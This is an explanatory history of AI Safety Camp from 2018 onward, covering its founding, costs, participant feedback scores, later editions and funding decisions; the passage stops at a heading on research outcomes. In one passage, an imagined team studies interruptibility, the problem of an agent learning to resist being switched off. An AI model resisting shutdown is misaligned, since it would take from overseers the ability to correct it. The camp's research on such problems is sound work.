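# The first AI Safety Camps, 2018 to 2020: what the organisers did and what they learned

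## How volunteers set up the first camp

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a programme for people who are new to AI safety research. Participants form small teams around a research question, prepare together online for some weeks, and finish with a period of intensive full-time work. The first camp took place in Las Palmas, on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria, in April 2018. Camps near Prague and Madrid followed, and a fourth, planned for Toronto in 2020, moved online. *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018), a retrospective by two of the first organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, is the main public account of how the programme began.

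AI safety, on the simplest definition, is the field that tries to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition fits poorly with some of the ways people in the field talk about their work. The camp's founders had something narrower in mind. They cared mostly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, and about strategy, meaning what governments and laboratories should do as the technology advances. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, describes the technical side as a search for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously.

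### Many newcomers, few people to train them

In 2017 the LessWrong user toonalfrink estimated that the field had about 50 researchers, in *Announcing AASAA*, a call for volunteers to build an online course. *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, a later LessWrong page about the same project, gives the figure as about 100. Toonalfrink had met many capable people who were willing to change careers but could not manage it. They had to learn each idea from the paper that introduced it, usually with nobody to answer questions, and even then they could not be sure their work would be good enough to earn a salary. The course project was named RAISE, and two of the camp's later organisers, Ellen and Nandi Schoots, worked on it. A course is much less help to people who have done the reading but have never carried out a piece of research. The organisers intended the camp to fill that gap, and described it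 as a natural next step after a course like RAISE.

Newcomers had this difficulty even though employers at the time thought they were short of people. For 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders of 17 organisations rated how much a lack of talent and a lack of money held them back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Talent scored 2.5 and money 1.2. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good; only some of the 17 organisations worked on AI.) But the write-up warned that its high valuations of recent hires overstated the value of a further hire, unless that person took little effort to select and train, so an organisation could badly need researchers and still have no use for a beginner.

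*Taking AI risk seriously* (2018), an Effective Altruism Forum post about conversations with the researcher Andrew Critch, advised some readers to take time off and think the problem through for themselves. Just as the camp was starting, one commenter objected that this route selects for people who can save enough to live on, work alone for long periods and turn their insights into papers unaided, and that it probably loses talented people who can't. The post's author largely agreed, called the situation a "mentorship bottleneck", and named AI Safety Camp among the efforts that ought to relieve it. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that a lack of senior people to supervise juniors was still a major constraint on technical organisations.

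### The founding team

Linsefors had this problem herself. She had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had studied AI safety online for about a year while working in another area. She wanted other researchers to work alongside in a supportive setting. In November 2017 she went to the Effective Altruism Global London conference to look for what she and Ellen later called a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others in her position. After trying out ideas on people in the corridors, she had a rough plan to rent a venue and invite others to attempt research together.

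Tom McGrath, a mathematics doctoral student at Imperial College London, overheard her describing it at an office hour held by the funder Open Philanthropy, and wanted to pursue it. Soon afterwards she met Ellen, then operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, and the two set up a Facebook group and a form for people to register interest. Schoots, a data scientist with a research master's in pure mathematics, found the group quickly, as did David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson who had done contract work for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Both joined the first organisers' call. The core team was complete within a week.

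McGrath took charge of preparing the teams, Ellen of meetings and logistics, and Schoots of interviews and the programme. Kristoffersson was the "international connector". The retrospective lists no such role for Linsefors, who initiated the camp. None of the five was an established safety researcher, although McGrath was about to begin an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kristoffersson was already collaborating on existential risk research.

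The organisers were volunteers in several countries who ran the project through Facebook chats and regular video calls. Their rule was to decide quickly what to do next and who would do it, so that half the team wouldn't be left waiting on a long, fruitless discussion. Ellen and Linsefors thought the coordination went well. They guessed that the team may have been unusually dedicated, because everyone on it had taken the initiative to seek it out. That seems plausible, and it means that other organisers could follow the same rule without getting the same result.

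### The proposal

The organisers published their plan, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), at the start of February 2018, about ten days before applications closed. It had four goals:

1. to get people started on concrete research that was meant to lead to published papers;
2. to make efficient use of the few experts available to train or organise newcomers;
3. to create a clear path from being interested or concerned to being an active researcher;
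4. to test a new method for building up a research field that is short of trained people.

About 20 participants would work in teams of three to five. They would propose their own topics within four areas: agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions), machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values. Advisers from established organisations would help turn each proposal into a single question that a team could answer in the time it had. The teams would then explore their questions online for several months, at five to ten hours a week with a weekly meeting, before spending two weeks together in person to write a first draft of a paper. They would meet in person because people can explore part-time and at a distance, but finishing a project takes concentrated work and a lot of discussion.

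The second goal explains most of this design. The organisers had asked around and concluded that experts would probably agree to help at the beginning and the end, but that few would help continuously. So they asked an adviser for one or two sessions of several hours while a team was choosing its question, and a similar amount of time to comment on the draft, as a peer reviewer would. In between, the team members were to teach and correct one another. The organisers acknowledged that this relationship would be looser than that between a doctoral student and a supervisor, but they considered the independence it forced on participants a benefit.

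The organisers illustrated what they hoped for with an imaginary team interested in interruptibility, the problem of building an agent that does not learn to resist being switched off. The members find each other through their applications and decide to test several approaches in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment in which an agent moves between squares. Advisers look at the plan, pick out the most promising parts and explain why some of the rest cannot work. The team writes code, finds that it needs a new gridworld, and gets tips from an engineer at DeepMind through its adviser. At the camp the members solve the technical problems they could not solve remotely and draft a paper, which a conference workshop later accepts. The experts spend perhaps a few days in total helping the team.

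The organisers did not want to use the camp to persuade people that alignment matters or to convert researchers from neighbouring fields. Ellen and Linsefors called that a very different project and thought it would mix badly with this one. Unlike a summer school, the camp had no teachers, and each team needed to have the knowledge its research required among its members. An individual could still arrive with no research experience and with gaps that teammates would fill.

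The organisers named the choice of question as one of the main places where the project could fail. They expected most projects to share three features. The question had to be tractable enough for a team to make progress in a short time, which ruled out anything very open-ended. It should stay close to current work, for instance by taking up a suggestion from the "future work" section of a recent paper. And it should split into parts that several people could work on at once, as when a team compares different solutions to the same problem. The organisers conceded that these criteria favour incremental research over new approaches. They defended this by saying that they were trying, at least in part, to produce researchers, who could take on riskier work later. I think that is a reasonable trade for a beginners' programme, but it means that a paper from the camp is mainly evidence that its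 authors can carry a project through.

The organisers set numerical targets for the camp. They expected three of the five teams to leave with initial results and a first draft that their advisers found promising. Within six months, they wanted at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising, and within a year, at least three participants with funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy. The organisers did not specify whose opinion would represent the research community's, and the target for jobs and grants made no allowance for participants who would have found a position anyway.

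### From a pilot for twelve to the full camp

The organisers first planned to hold one camp, in July 2018, in Berlin or the UK. Then a member of the Facebook group suggested Las Palmas. It was cheap and warm, and collaborators on the island could arrange a venue, a job that fell mostly to Karol Kubicki. So the team added a small pilot there in April to find out whether the format worked. Greg Colbourn, who was planning a hotel in England where people could live and work on such projects, made a cancellable booking for a 12-person apartment. In the February proposal, the pilot was still only a test of the event. Participants would then choose and explore projects online from April to July, before the real camp in July or August, probably at Colbourn's hotel.

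Thirty-two people applied, most of them with strong applications, and the apartment could not hold everyone the organisers wanted to take. The organisers booked an entire hostel in Las Palmas rather than turn most applicants away or ask them to wait for July. They moved the full camp forward to April, which left them three months less to plan it.

It also meant that the team lost its chance to test the format at a smaller scale. The pilot was supposed to expose faults while they were still easy to fix, but now the format would run for the first time at full size. The online phase shrank from about three months to roughly six weeks, and the time together from two weeks to ten days. The team did not lower its targets to match. Ellen and Linsefors wrote that as the pilot grew, the team "implicitly worked towards" the outcomes it had set for the main camp.

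The organisers said the lack of time had one good effect, which was that it made them concentrate on the essentials. But it also had them "chasing the clock" at every step, and they made costly mistakes. The two examples they gave in public were rushing out documents and spending too little time comparing venues. They recorded many more lessons in a 14-page internal review, so the published list of mistakes is their own selection.

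When the camp ended, most of the original organisers were exhausted and did not plan to lead another soon. A group of participants organised the second camp with the Czech effective altruism association. Ellen returned to co-organise the third and fourth camps.

### What it cost

The camp cost €11,572, excluding some items that organisers paid for themselves. The venue cost €6,932, about three-fifths of the total. Prepaid meals came to €2,336 and refunds for plane tickets to €1,400. The total was about €579 for each of the 20 participants.

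Four donors provided nearly all the money:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lotta and Claes Linsefors | €4,000 |
| Greg Colbourn | €3,430 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | €3,223 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | €2,961 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a Californian non-profit that works on alignment, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the wider effective altruism movement. Small gifts from Kubicki and McGrath brought the camp's income to €13,705.

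The figure of €579 is low partly because the organisers were not paid. Their evenings and weekends over about five months were the largest contribution it leaves out. In *Consider paying me (or another entrepreneur) to create services for effective altruism*, Ellen (2020) described this arrangement as usual for projects like his. He wrote that funders hesitated to cover more than basic running costs for new services, and that he often did good work without pay. About twenty other organisers and founders had told him of stress, overwhelm or exhaustion. He was asking for money at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasise these problems, but his account fits what happened after the Gran Canaria camp, which left most of its organisers worn out. Effective Altruism Netherlands, which had held the camp's funds in its bank account, passed the surplus of about €2,130 to the Czech association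 for the camp in Prague.

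## Gran Canaria, April 2018: how the camp ran and what its organisers would change

All 20 participants in the first camp filled in a feedback form on the last day. They gave the camp as a whole an average of 4.75 out of 5, according to the statistics AI Safety Camp keeps on its editions, so at least 15 of them gave it full marks. They rated the weeks before the camp lower, and the food lowest.

| What participants rated | Average mark out of 5 |
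|---|---|
| The camp as a whole | 4.75 |
| The other participants | 4.6 |
| Research sprint | 4.5 |
| Location | 4.5 |
| Their own team | 4.3 |
| Topic generation | 4.17 |
| How well informed they were | 4.15 |
| Application process | 3.85 |
| Accommodation | 3.7 |
| Preparation phase | 3.59 |
| Team formation | 3.39 |
| Food | 3.3 |

The respondents were about to go home after ten days on a warm island with new friends, so their high marks deserve some discount. The differences between the marks are more informative, because the same good mood affected all of them. A difference of 0.1 means little, though, because two people changing their minds by one point would produce it. Some of the forms may have come from organisers, at least two of whom did research in the teams. Not everyone answered every question. The average of twenty whole-number marks is always a multiple of 0.05, but the averages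 for topic generation, the preparation phase and team formation are not, so two or three people must have skipped those questions.

### Getting a place and a team

Applications closed on 12 February, and the organisers invited every applicant to an interview call. Ellen and Linsefors counted 32 applicants, of whom the organisers accepted 25, and four of those could not come. AI Safety Camp's statistics give 31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 people at the camp. The counts may differ because only one includes organisers who also did research. AI Safety Camp's list of team outputs puts Linsefors in the team Safe AF, and McGrath and Kubicki in a team on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings while carrying out a task. By either count, the organisers accepted about four in five applicants, or slightly more. Most of the selection had happened earlier, when people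 decided whether they knew enough to apply.

The organisers then asked participants to list the topics they would like to work on, and held a series of calls to form teams around the most popular ones. This produced five teams, each with one topic, and each participant joined one team. To allow six weeks of preparation before 12 April, the teams must have existed by about the start of March, so the interviews, offers and topic calls had to fit into less than about three weeks.

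Nobody had a firm place during that time, because the organisers had accepted applicants on the condition that they find a research team. Ellen and Linsefors later listed this among the things to improve because it left people uncertain. An applicant could do well in the interview, keep ten days in April free, and still lose their place if no team formed around a topic they could work on.

The condition came from a harder problem, that the choices of people, topics and teams all depend on one another. If the organisers accept the strongest applicants first, they may end up with a good researcher whose interests nobody shares. If they form teams first, they have to turn down strong applicants who fit no team. If they choose topics first, the people who like a topic may lack a skill it needs, but a well-matched team that chooses its topic afterwards may never agree on one. At the first camp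 the organisers tried "to do everything at the same time", which they thought worked out okay but was hard to follow. Ellen and Linsefors set out these options without recommending an order for the next camp, and asked readers for suggestions.

The feedback supports the organisers' view. Team formation got the second-lowest mark, 3.39, and the application process got 3.85. Topic generation did much better, at 4.17, so participants seem to have been fairly content with the topics and less content with how they ended up in a team. They also felt reasonably well informed (4.15), which suggests the trouble came more from the organisers having no firm answers for a while than from poor communication. The form had one question for the whole process, so the marks can't separate the uncertainty of a conditional place from the confusion of settling everything at once. Participants gave their own team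 4.3, which fits the organisers' view that the result was better than the procedure.

The organisers also recommended limiting teams to four people, based on a single case. A five-person team working on irrationality had split into two sub-groups because one of its topics seemed too small for five. The case could equally support choosing bigger topics. *AI Safety Research Camp* had called for questions that could be divided up, and a question that can't be will leave somebody idle in a team of four as well.

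Still, a limit on numbers is much easier to apply than a judgement about scope, and participants at the next camp, near Prague, independently favoured the same number. When AI Safety Camp asked them for the ideal team size, 14 of the 20 who answered said four, five said three, and one said three and a half. Their own teams averaged fewer than three people, with 27 participants in ten teams, so they were not just endorsing the size they already had. One participant chose four because somebody is fairly likely to drop out.

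### Six weeks online, with advisers who answered slowly

The preparation phase was mainly for reading, so that nobody would have to spend their time in Las Palmas studying papers. Teams kept in touch through Slack and calls, and some members met in person. The organisers let each team decide how to use the weeks. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote a research proposal and sent it for comment to senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute.

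If participants kept to the planned five to ten hours a week, they arrived having done 30 to 60 hours of work, or about one full-time week. On average they found the workload close to right, rating its intensity 2.83 on a scale where 3 was best, though that average could hide some people who wanted more and others who wanted less. But they rated the preparation phase as a whole only 3.59. Ellen and Linsefors proposed no changes to this phase apart from the contact with advisers, so participants were less satisfied with it than the published lessons suggest. The averages come without comments, so the reason is unclear. Teams that had never worked together, with no set structure and often no adviser, may have had trouble getting started.

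Many of the senior researchers whom the organisers asked to advise teams took a long time to answer emails, presumably because they were busy. If the organisers waited until the teams had chosen their topics, they could write to the right specialists, but the replies might come too late to be useful. If they wrote earlier, they would use up the goodwill of many senior people whose work turned out to be unrelated to the teams' topics.

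The organisers had no time to work out a strategy, so they found some people willing to advise and left the teams to contact them. At least two of the three advisers Ellen and Linsefors named already had a connection with the camp: Krakovna had commented on the February proposal, and McGrath's internship was with Evans. Perhaps advisers are more likely to reply to people they know than to strangers, which would be a problem for a programme meant to help people without connections.

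Ellen and Linsefors expected the problem to ease at later camps because the next organisers were starting earlier. They also asked experienced researchers reading their post to offer a few hours to help with proposals and drafts. An earlier start helps only if participants also choose their topics earlier, because the difficulty comes from having to find an expert on a topic they have already chosen. Letting experts choose the topics, as the 2022 edition did, removes this difficulty but takes away much of the freedom that participants had at the first camp.

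No feedback score covers any of this, because the first rating for mentors and feedback in the statistics from AI Safety Camp is from the 2020 camp. The organisers can reliably say how slowly people answered their emails, but how much the delays harmed the teams is unknown.

### Ten days in Las Palmas

The research sprint ran from 12 to 22 April, counting the days of arrival and departure.

| Day | Programme |
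|---|---|
| 1 | Arrival, starting ceremony |
| 2 | Team research |
| 3 | Team research |
| 4 | Presentations of research ideas, half a day off |
| 5 | Team debugging, research ducking in pairs, team research |
| 6 | Hamming circles across teams, team research, research ducking in pairs |
| 7 | Day off |
| 8 | Team research |
| 9 | Team research, a participant's talk on AlphaZero, career circle |
| 10 | Team research, research presentations, closing ceremony |
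| 11 | Feedback form, departure |

The organisers thought of the programme as three arcs: days 1 to 4, days 4 to 7 and days 7 to 11. In each arc the workload rose and then fell. They hoped that teams could work very hard for a few days at a time without burning out if they knew a rest was always coming soon. Each team also had to explain its idea to everyone else by day 4, while it still had most of the camp left to change it.

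The sprint's score of 4.5 is consistent with the arcs having worked, but participants could have enjoyed an evenly paced camp just as much. The published scores don't cover tiredness or pace.

### Ducking and Hamming circles

The organisers set aside time on days 5 and 6 for sessions to help teams that had got stuck.

Research ducking comes from programming. Some programmers explain a fault in their code to a rubber duck, because spelling out every step often reveals the mistake. *How to Play a Support Role in Research Conversations*, a later guide, recommends an "upgraded rubber duck", a human partner who helps the researcher sort out their own thoughts rather than trying to solve the problem. The partner tries to form an accurate picture of the researcher's idea. They ask for an example or a case where the idea would not apply, or they repeat what they have understood and ask what is missing.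 To answer, the researcher has to turn a vague intuition into something definite. The partner avoids bringing in a ready-made theorem that sounds similar, because the conversation would then shift from the half-formed idea to the theorem.

*training regime day 11 socratic ducking* describes a more restrained version, in which the listener asks at most one question every five minutes or so and saves any advice for afterwards. Ellen and Linsefors did not record which version the camp used. Neither version requires an expert listener, which suited a camp that was short of experts.

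Hamming circles are slower and more personal. They are named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. The Centre for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning and decision-making, used the circles at its workshops. *Appendix: How to run a successful Hamming circle* describes the procedure. Three to five people, ideally four, spend about 20 minutes on one person's biggest obstacle, then take a short break and move on to the next person. The speaker should explain the background in no more than about five minutes, to leave time for help. The problem need not concern work. People at the Centre's workshops brought doubts about graduate school, failing relationships and a start-up that needed $250,000. The group usually tries to understand the problem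 before looking for a solution.

A few participants told the organisers that the support sessions were surprisingly useful. But Ellen and Linsefors concluded that holding them during the day had kept teams from their research, and suggested that future camps offer only Hamming circles and research ducking, as optional evening sessions. According to the guide, a Hamming circle of four people takes about 130 minutes, and the camp held one on the same day as a ducking session. Only days 2, 3 and 8 were scheduled entirely for team research.

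Moving the circles to the evening also brings the camp closer to the Centre's practice. Its workshops held them on the second-to-last evening, partly so that people would know and trust one another by then. One drawback, which a facilitator raised in a comment on the guide, is that after three turns everyone may be too tired to do much for the last person. The facilitator's remedy was to cut each turn to 15 minutes.

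The recommendation to make the sessions optional is harder to judge. According to the guide, everyone in a circle should want help with something, which is a reason not to make anyone attend. But people who found the sessions surprisingly useful had presumably not expected much from them, and might have stayed away if given the choice. No published score covers the sessions, so the recommendation rests on what the organisers saw and on a few participants' remarks.

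### Mentors, walks and the hostel

Ben Sancetta and Anne Wissemann, both experienced mentors from the Centre for Applied Rationality's workshops, helped participants with personal problems and with trouble in their teams. Wissemann also took care of supplies. The two had little to do as mentors, because people got along well and only a handful asked for a one-to-one conversation. A camp where a team fell out badly would have tested the arrangement better, but Ellen and Linsefors still thought the mentors worth having. Some participants liked being able to drop in and complain, knowing that it would not weigh on the listener.

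Participants organised much of the rest themselves. They wrote proposals on a blackboard in the dining room, and others joined in if they liked the idea. They did yoga in the morning, walked on the beach, hiked in the mountains and went out for dinner in groups. One participant gave the talk on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had recently learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Ellen and Linsefors recommended this approach to anyone running a research event, because participants can then make up for whatever the organisers have missed. Participants rated the amount of socialising at 2.95 on a scale where 3 was best, which fits that advice but can't confirm it. One of the two added in a comment that people had been serious about their research and had also helped when there were dishes to wash.

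Participants rated the hostel's location 4.5 but the accommodation only 3.7, which supports the organisers' admission that they had compared too few venues. Food got the lowest rating, 3.3. The prepaid meals cost at most about €12 a day per participant.

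## Prague, Ávila and Toronto: what later organisers changed

The organisers of the second camp arranged better food and beds than the first team, and spent slightly less per person. They had less success with the weeks before the camp. AI Safety Camp has asked participants many of the same questions at each camp, so its statistics allow a rough comparison of the first four.

| | Gran Canaria | Prague | Madrid | Toronto (online) |
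|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12–22 April 2018 | 4–14 October 2018 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | 1–10 May 2020 |
| Participants | 20 | 27 | 28 | 24 |
| Teams | 5 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Cost per participant | €579 | €547 | €750 | $465 |
| Application process | 3.85 | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.22 |
| Preparation phase | 3.59 | 3.33 | 3.85 | 3.83 |
| Topic generation | 4.17 | 3.19 | 3.92 | 4.11 |
| Team formation | 3.39 | 3.95 | 4.27 | 3.83 |
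| Research sprint | 4.5 | 4.48 | 4.23 | no score |
| The camp as a whole | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.46 | 3.83 (reworded) |

Each score is an average out of 5 from roughly 20 to 25 people, mostly different each time, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

### Prague, October 2018

Johannes Heidecke led a team of six that included Anne Wissemann, who had been a mentor at the first camp in Las Palmas. Ellen, who had also been involved in that camp, advised from outside the team. The new organisers kept the format almost unchanged. AI Safety Camp announced seven weeks of online preparation in groups of three to five, one week more than before, followed by ten days together. Attendance was free. The aim was slightly broader than in the original proposal, because a team could now finish with a long blog post or a code repository instead of a paper.

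The venue was at Loutí, in the countryside near Prague. Participants rated the food 4.62, up from 3.3, and the accommodation 4.67, up from 3.7. The remaining complaints were about flies, pillows and overheated bedrooms. The cost per head also fell by €32, so the first team's regret about not comparing venues looks justified.

The score for the application process rose too, from 3.85 to 4.57. At Gran Canaria, applicants' places had been conditional until they found a team. When AI Safety Camp surveyed 21 of the 27 Prague participants, several said they had not understood how the organisers would choose topics and form teams, but nobody complained about not knowing whether they had a place.

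The score for topic generation fell by almost a full point, the largest drop in the table, and seven of the 21 respondents gave it 1 or 2. Judging by their comments, participants proposed topics, discussed them on calls and voted, and the organisers then built teams from people's preferences. One respondent avoided a couple of groups because their proposals described an interesting area but didn't make clear what the group wanted to accomplish. The respondent wanted the organisers to insist on a concise research question before anyone joined a team. A question would let a team discard reading that didn't help answer it, and would make it easier to see when the team was attempting too much. Another respondent wanted the proposals to be deeper and more concrete before people voted on them.

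The vote could also leave a team with a topic that none of its members had proposed. One respondent said their team had no shared idea and was made up of people whose preferences had not matched anyone else's. Another suggested assigning people by an algorithm, so that no two participants would want to swap places. Most people were still content with their teams, and team formation scored 3.95. People liked the sorting into teams better than the topics, the reverse of the first camp. This fits Ellen and Linsefors's argument that topics and teams constrain each other, though two camps are too few to show it.

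### Why the preparation phase scored badly

The Prague survey includes comments on this phase, which the Gran Canaria scores lacked. Ten of the 21 respondents thought the preparation was not intense enough, and two thought it too intense. People travelled, moved house or got busy, and teams became less coordinated. One respondent's team lost momentum as soon as it had formed, and it was unclear who was responsible for restarting its work. Another found it hard to do mathematics over the internet.

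Respondents mostly asked for more pressure. They suggested small compulsory deliverables, check-ins or written reports every week or two, regular calls by default, and a project leader in most teams. Two wanted a chance to change teams after the first few weeks. However, one person had enjoyed not being managed by the organisers, and another doubted that closer involvement would be worth the organisers' time for most teams, although their own team could have used it. A short fortnightly report would probably have satisfied both groups, since it would take a team that is doing well very little time.

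The teams were also smaller than planned. The organisers accepted 37 people and 27 came, which left an average of 2.7 in each of the ten teams. One respondent, who wrote that "we effectively lost half our team", praised a teammate who had kept working hard afterwards. Another had one teammate who never arrived and a second who lost interest in the topic. Experiences like these help explain why most respondents named four as the ideal team size.

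Ellen and Linsefors had hoped that an earlier start would make advisers easier to reach. It may have helped some teams, including one that got comments from three advisers "in surprisingly much detail". But another respondent had expected more help from senior researchers because of what they had heard in the interview, a third would have liked tips on whom to contact, and a fourth thought advice was especially hard to find in AI strategy. Getting expert help still seems to have depended a good deal on the team.

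The Prague sprint scored almost exactly the same as the one in Las Palmas. Respondents said their returns began to diminish anywhere from after two days to not at all, so no single length would have suited everyone. One participant worked very well for two days, until the first presentation, then felt finished and got little more done, though others found the deadlines useful.

### Madrid, April and May 2019

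AI Safety Camp's statistics list the third camp as in Madrid, and the organisers' grant application as near Madrid. Ávila, a town roughly 90 kilometres north-west of Madrid, would fit the second description, but neither document mentions it.

Ellen was an organiser again, and Heidecke and Kristina Nemcova stayed on from Prague. Seven of the 40 people accepted were organisers, and five of those seven had taken part in an earlier camp. This was a practical way to hand over the work, since the people taking it on already knew what a camp was like. It also meant that most of the eight organisers were trying to do research while running the event.

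Participants gave higher ratings to the parts of the camp that had gone worst in Prague. Preparation rose by half a point, topic generation by almost three-quarters of a point, and team formation to 4.27, the highest of the four camps. These gains are what one would expect if the organisers had followed the Prague respondents' suggestions, but AI Safety Camp has not said which ones they adopted. The application promised "tightly-defined research projects", but this may not have been a response to the complaint about vague topics, because the announcement for Prague had used the same words.

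The organisers nevertheless call this "probably our least well-organised edition". They give no reasons, and the participants' scores only partly agree. People felt better informed than at either earlier camp (4.62), but they rated the sprint and the camp as a whole lower. There are no scores for location, accommodation or food. The cost per participant rose to €750, again without a published breakdown. The organisers also collected the views of participants who seemed more advanced, for instance because they had published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation. Those views were mixed. One experienced researcher and organiser concluded that the camp was "on the edge of fundable", which mattered because the programme was about to depend on grants.

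### The Long-Term Future Fund and the worry about conflict

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and grants them to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, gave the Madrid camp $25,000. That was about €22,000 at the time, and the camp recorded an income of €21,980, so the grant was probably its only income.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, gave his reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report. He had heard broadly good things from past participants. The camp seemed to steer people towards rigorous technical work, and Europe had few other openings for newcomers to alignment. The cost was also small compared with the impact he expected. But he could not say whether he had seen significant positive outcomes from the earlier camps. He also thought that, because there was so little else in Europe, a mediocre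 camp could do lasting harm by becoming the centre of the field there.

His main fear, though, was interpersonal conflict, which reviews of the earlier camps suggested to him had "negatively affected many participants". He thought a serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do real damage. Nicole Ross of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had considered funding the camp herself, worried that very able people might leave with a low opinion of the field, either after a bad experience or because they were far ahead of the other participants. She was also concerned that any residential event carries a risk of harm such as sexual harassment, which inexperienced organisers may handle badly.

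There is little published evidence of widespread conflict. Ellen and Linsefors had reported little friction in Las Palmas. In the Prague survey, seven of the 21 respondents said somebody had made their experience worse. Four of them had trouble working with a particular person, though one said the effect was not large. The other three mentioned a participant who cried a lot, a roommate who screamed at night, and a couple of "crackpots". Only one respondent rated their own team below 3, and nobody rated the participants as a group that low. This looks like a few unhappy teams at an otherwise friendly camp. However, AI Safety Camp replaced some answers about such people with more neutral versions in the published document, to protect people's privacy. If Habryka saw fuller accounts, he may have had better grounds than the public record shows.

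In their next application, which the Long-Term Future Fund reproduced in *August 2019* (2019), the organisers named personal conflict as a risk of any retreat lasting several days, and said that a badly run camp could discourage capable people. To prevent both, they offered participants anonymous contact points on site and outside the camp, and they also paid attention to well-being during the online phase. The outside contact improves on having only mentors at the venue, because a participant may not want to complain to a friend of the organisers. It does less for the more common problem in the Prague survey, a teammate who is hard to work with or does not do their share. Letting people change teams early on would help more with that.

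### A separate programme, and a worry about mentoring

That second application was for $41,000, and the plan was more ambitious. Participants would first attend a workshop of three or four days, with experienced alignment researchers present, to develop projects and form teams. They would then work online for several weeks, meet again for a retreat of six or seven days, and receive mentoring afterwards. For the first time, the organisers proposed to bring people together before they chose their topics. This addressed several complaints from Prague, including one about awkward calls between people who had never met.

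Habryka recommended the grant but was less certain of it than of any other he recommended in that round. By then his main concern was that participants got too little feedback. He thought it a very good sign that everyone at the Prague camp had produced something, such as a write-up or a code repository. But he could find no alignment researcher who had commented on any of it, perhaps because a code repository takes so long to assess. He considered feedback on research directions one of the most important things a newcomer can get. The planned workshop reassured him somewhat. After approving the grant, he learned that some of what he had heard about the camp was about a different event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School, which shared some of its organisers. He wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating much more thoroughly.

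The organisers renamed this project the AI Safety Research Program. It ran from October 2019 to March 2020, and 44 people went through its application process, according to the program's *AISRP 2019*. It became a separate branch, and AI Safety Camp counts the camp planned for Toronto as its fourth edition.

Three months after the August round, Habryka (2019) recommended $29,000 for Toronto, the fund's third grant to the camps. He had contacted more past participants since August, and their answers were "overall, quite positive". He had also come to think that such programmes mattered more than he had supposed. In his November report, which was much shorter than the earlier ones, he did not discuss mentoring again.

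### Toronto moves online

The fourth camp had a largely new team of seven organisers, and Ellen was the only one who remained from the Madrid team. They had raised $40,014 to bring people to Toronto in May 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic made that impossible, so they held the ten-day sprint in video-call rooms on a similar schedule. Twenty-four people took part in six teams, which averaged the recommended four members.

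A Prague participant had written that being in the same place was vital for reaching a shared understanding, but less so for doing the work. If so, an online camp should suffer most at the start of a project and in everything outside the research. At the online Toronto camp, topic generation still scored well (4.11), and preparation, which had always been online, scored about the same as in Madrid. The score for team formation fell by 0.44. Participants were fairly happy with the technology (4.17) but rated their own productivity only 3.33.

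Their satisfaction with the camp was 3.83, well below the 4.46 from Madrid. The comparison is loose, because the organisers had previously asked people how they felt about the camp and now asked how satisfied they were. People were also somewhat less inclined to recommend the camp to a friend, so the new wording is unlikely to account for the whole drop. Participants in the 2021 edition, which was also online, gave it 4.16 on the same question, so meeting online did not make the lower score unavoidable. The 2021 organisers had months to plan for that format, and they spread the programme from January to the end of May.

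Meeting online may have weakened participants' lasting ties to people outside their own team. From 2020, AI Safety Camp asked participants how likely they were to contact someone from the camp for help. For members of their own team, the average has stayed between 4.0 and 4.33. For people in other teams, it was 3.28 in 2020, then 3.0, 2.74 and 2.5 at the next three online editions, and 2.5 again in 2024. Part of the reason must be size, since it is hard to get to know a hundred people on video calls. The organisers didn't ask this at any in-person camp, so there is no baseline. Even so, the programme was intended to connect isolated newcomers, and it now connects them mostly with four or five others.

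Moving the Toronto camp online left the organisers with an unusual surplus of $28,852, or 72% of what they had raised. They had spent $11,162, which is a lot for a camp without a venue. The 2021 edition, also online, raised no money of its own. It cost $10,191, which the Toronto grant covered, and left $18,660 in the account.

### From participants' topics to research leads

After 2020 the programme met in person only once, when the organisers invited a small group back to Loutí in October 2022. The larger change was that mentors, instead of participants, chose the topics for the online edition that began in January 2022. Applications rose from 39 to 229, and the score for mentors and feedback from 3.58 to 4.11. Participants seem to have gained better guidance and lost some freedom, and overall satisfaction stayed at 4.16.

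Since 2023, people who want to run a project have applied first, as research leads. The organisers select the proposals, and each lead then recruits a team. The topic is therefore chosen before the people, an order that Ellen and Linsefors had left open in 2018. Every team now includes the person who proposed its topic and has somebody responsible for keeping it moving, which meets two of the requests from Prague. The leads also do much of the interviewing, which saves the organisers work.

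With this format, newcomers lose the chance to learn how to choose a question unless they apply as leads. A lead is not necessarily a senior researcher, so Habryka's worry about feedback could apply even to a well-led team. The statistics include no mentoring score after 2022 that would settle this. Satisfaction dropped to 3.88 in the first year with research leads and recovered to 4.05 in 2024, slightly below that of the mentor-led edition. Having a lead does not guarantee that a team stays together, since five projects were cancelled and two split in 2024.

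The format's clearest advantage is that it can grow. Linsefors and Ellen ran the 2025 programme with Robert Kralisch. They admitted 31 of the 51 people who applied to lead projects, at least nine of whom had been to an earlier edition. Another 418 people applied to join their teams. From January to April, 156 team members worked online in 31 teams of about five.

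## What came of the research and the participants

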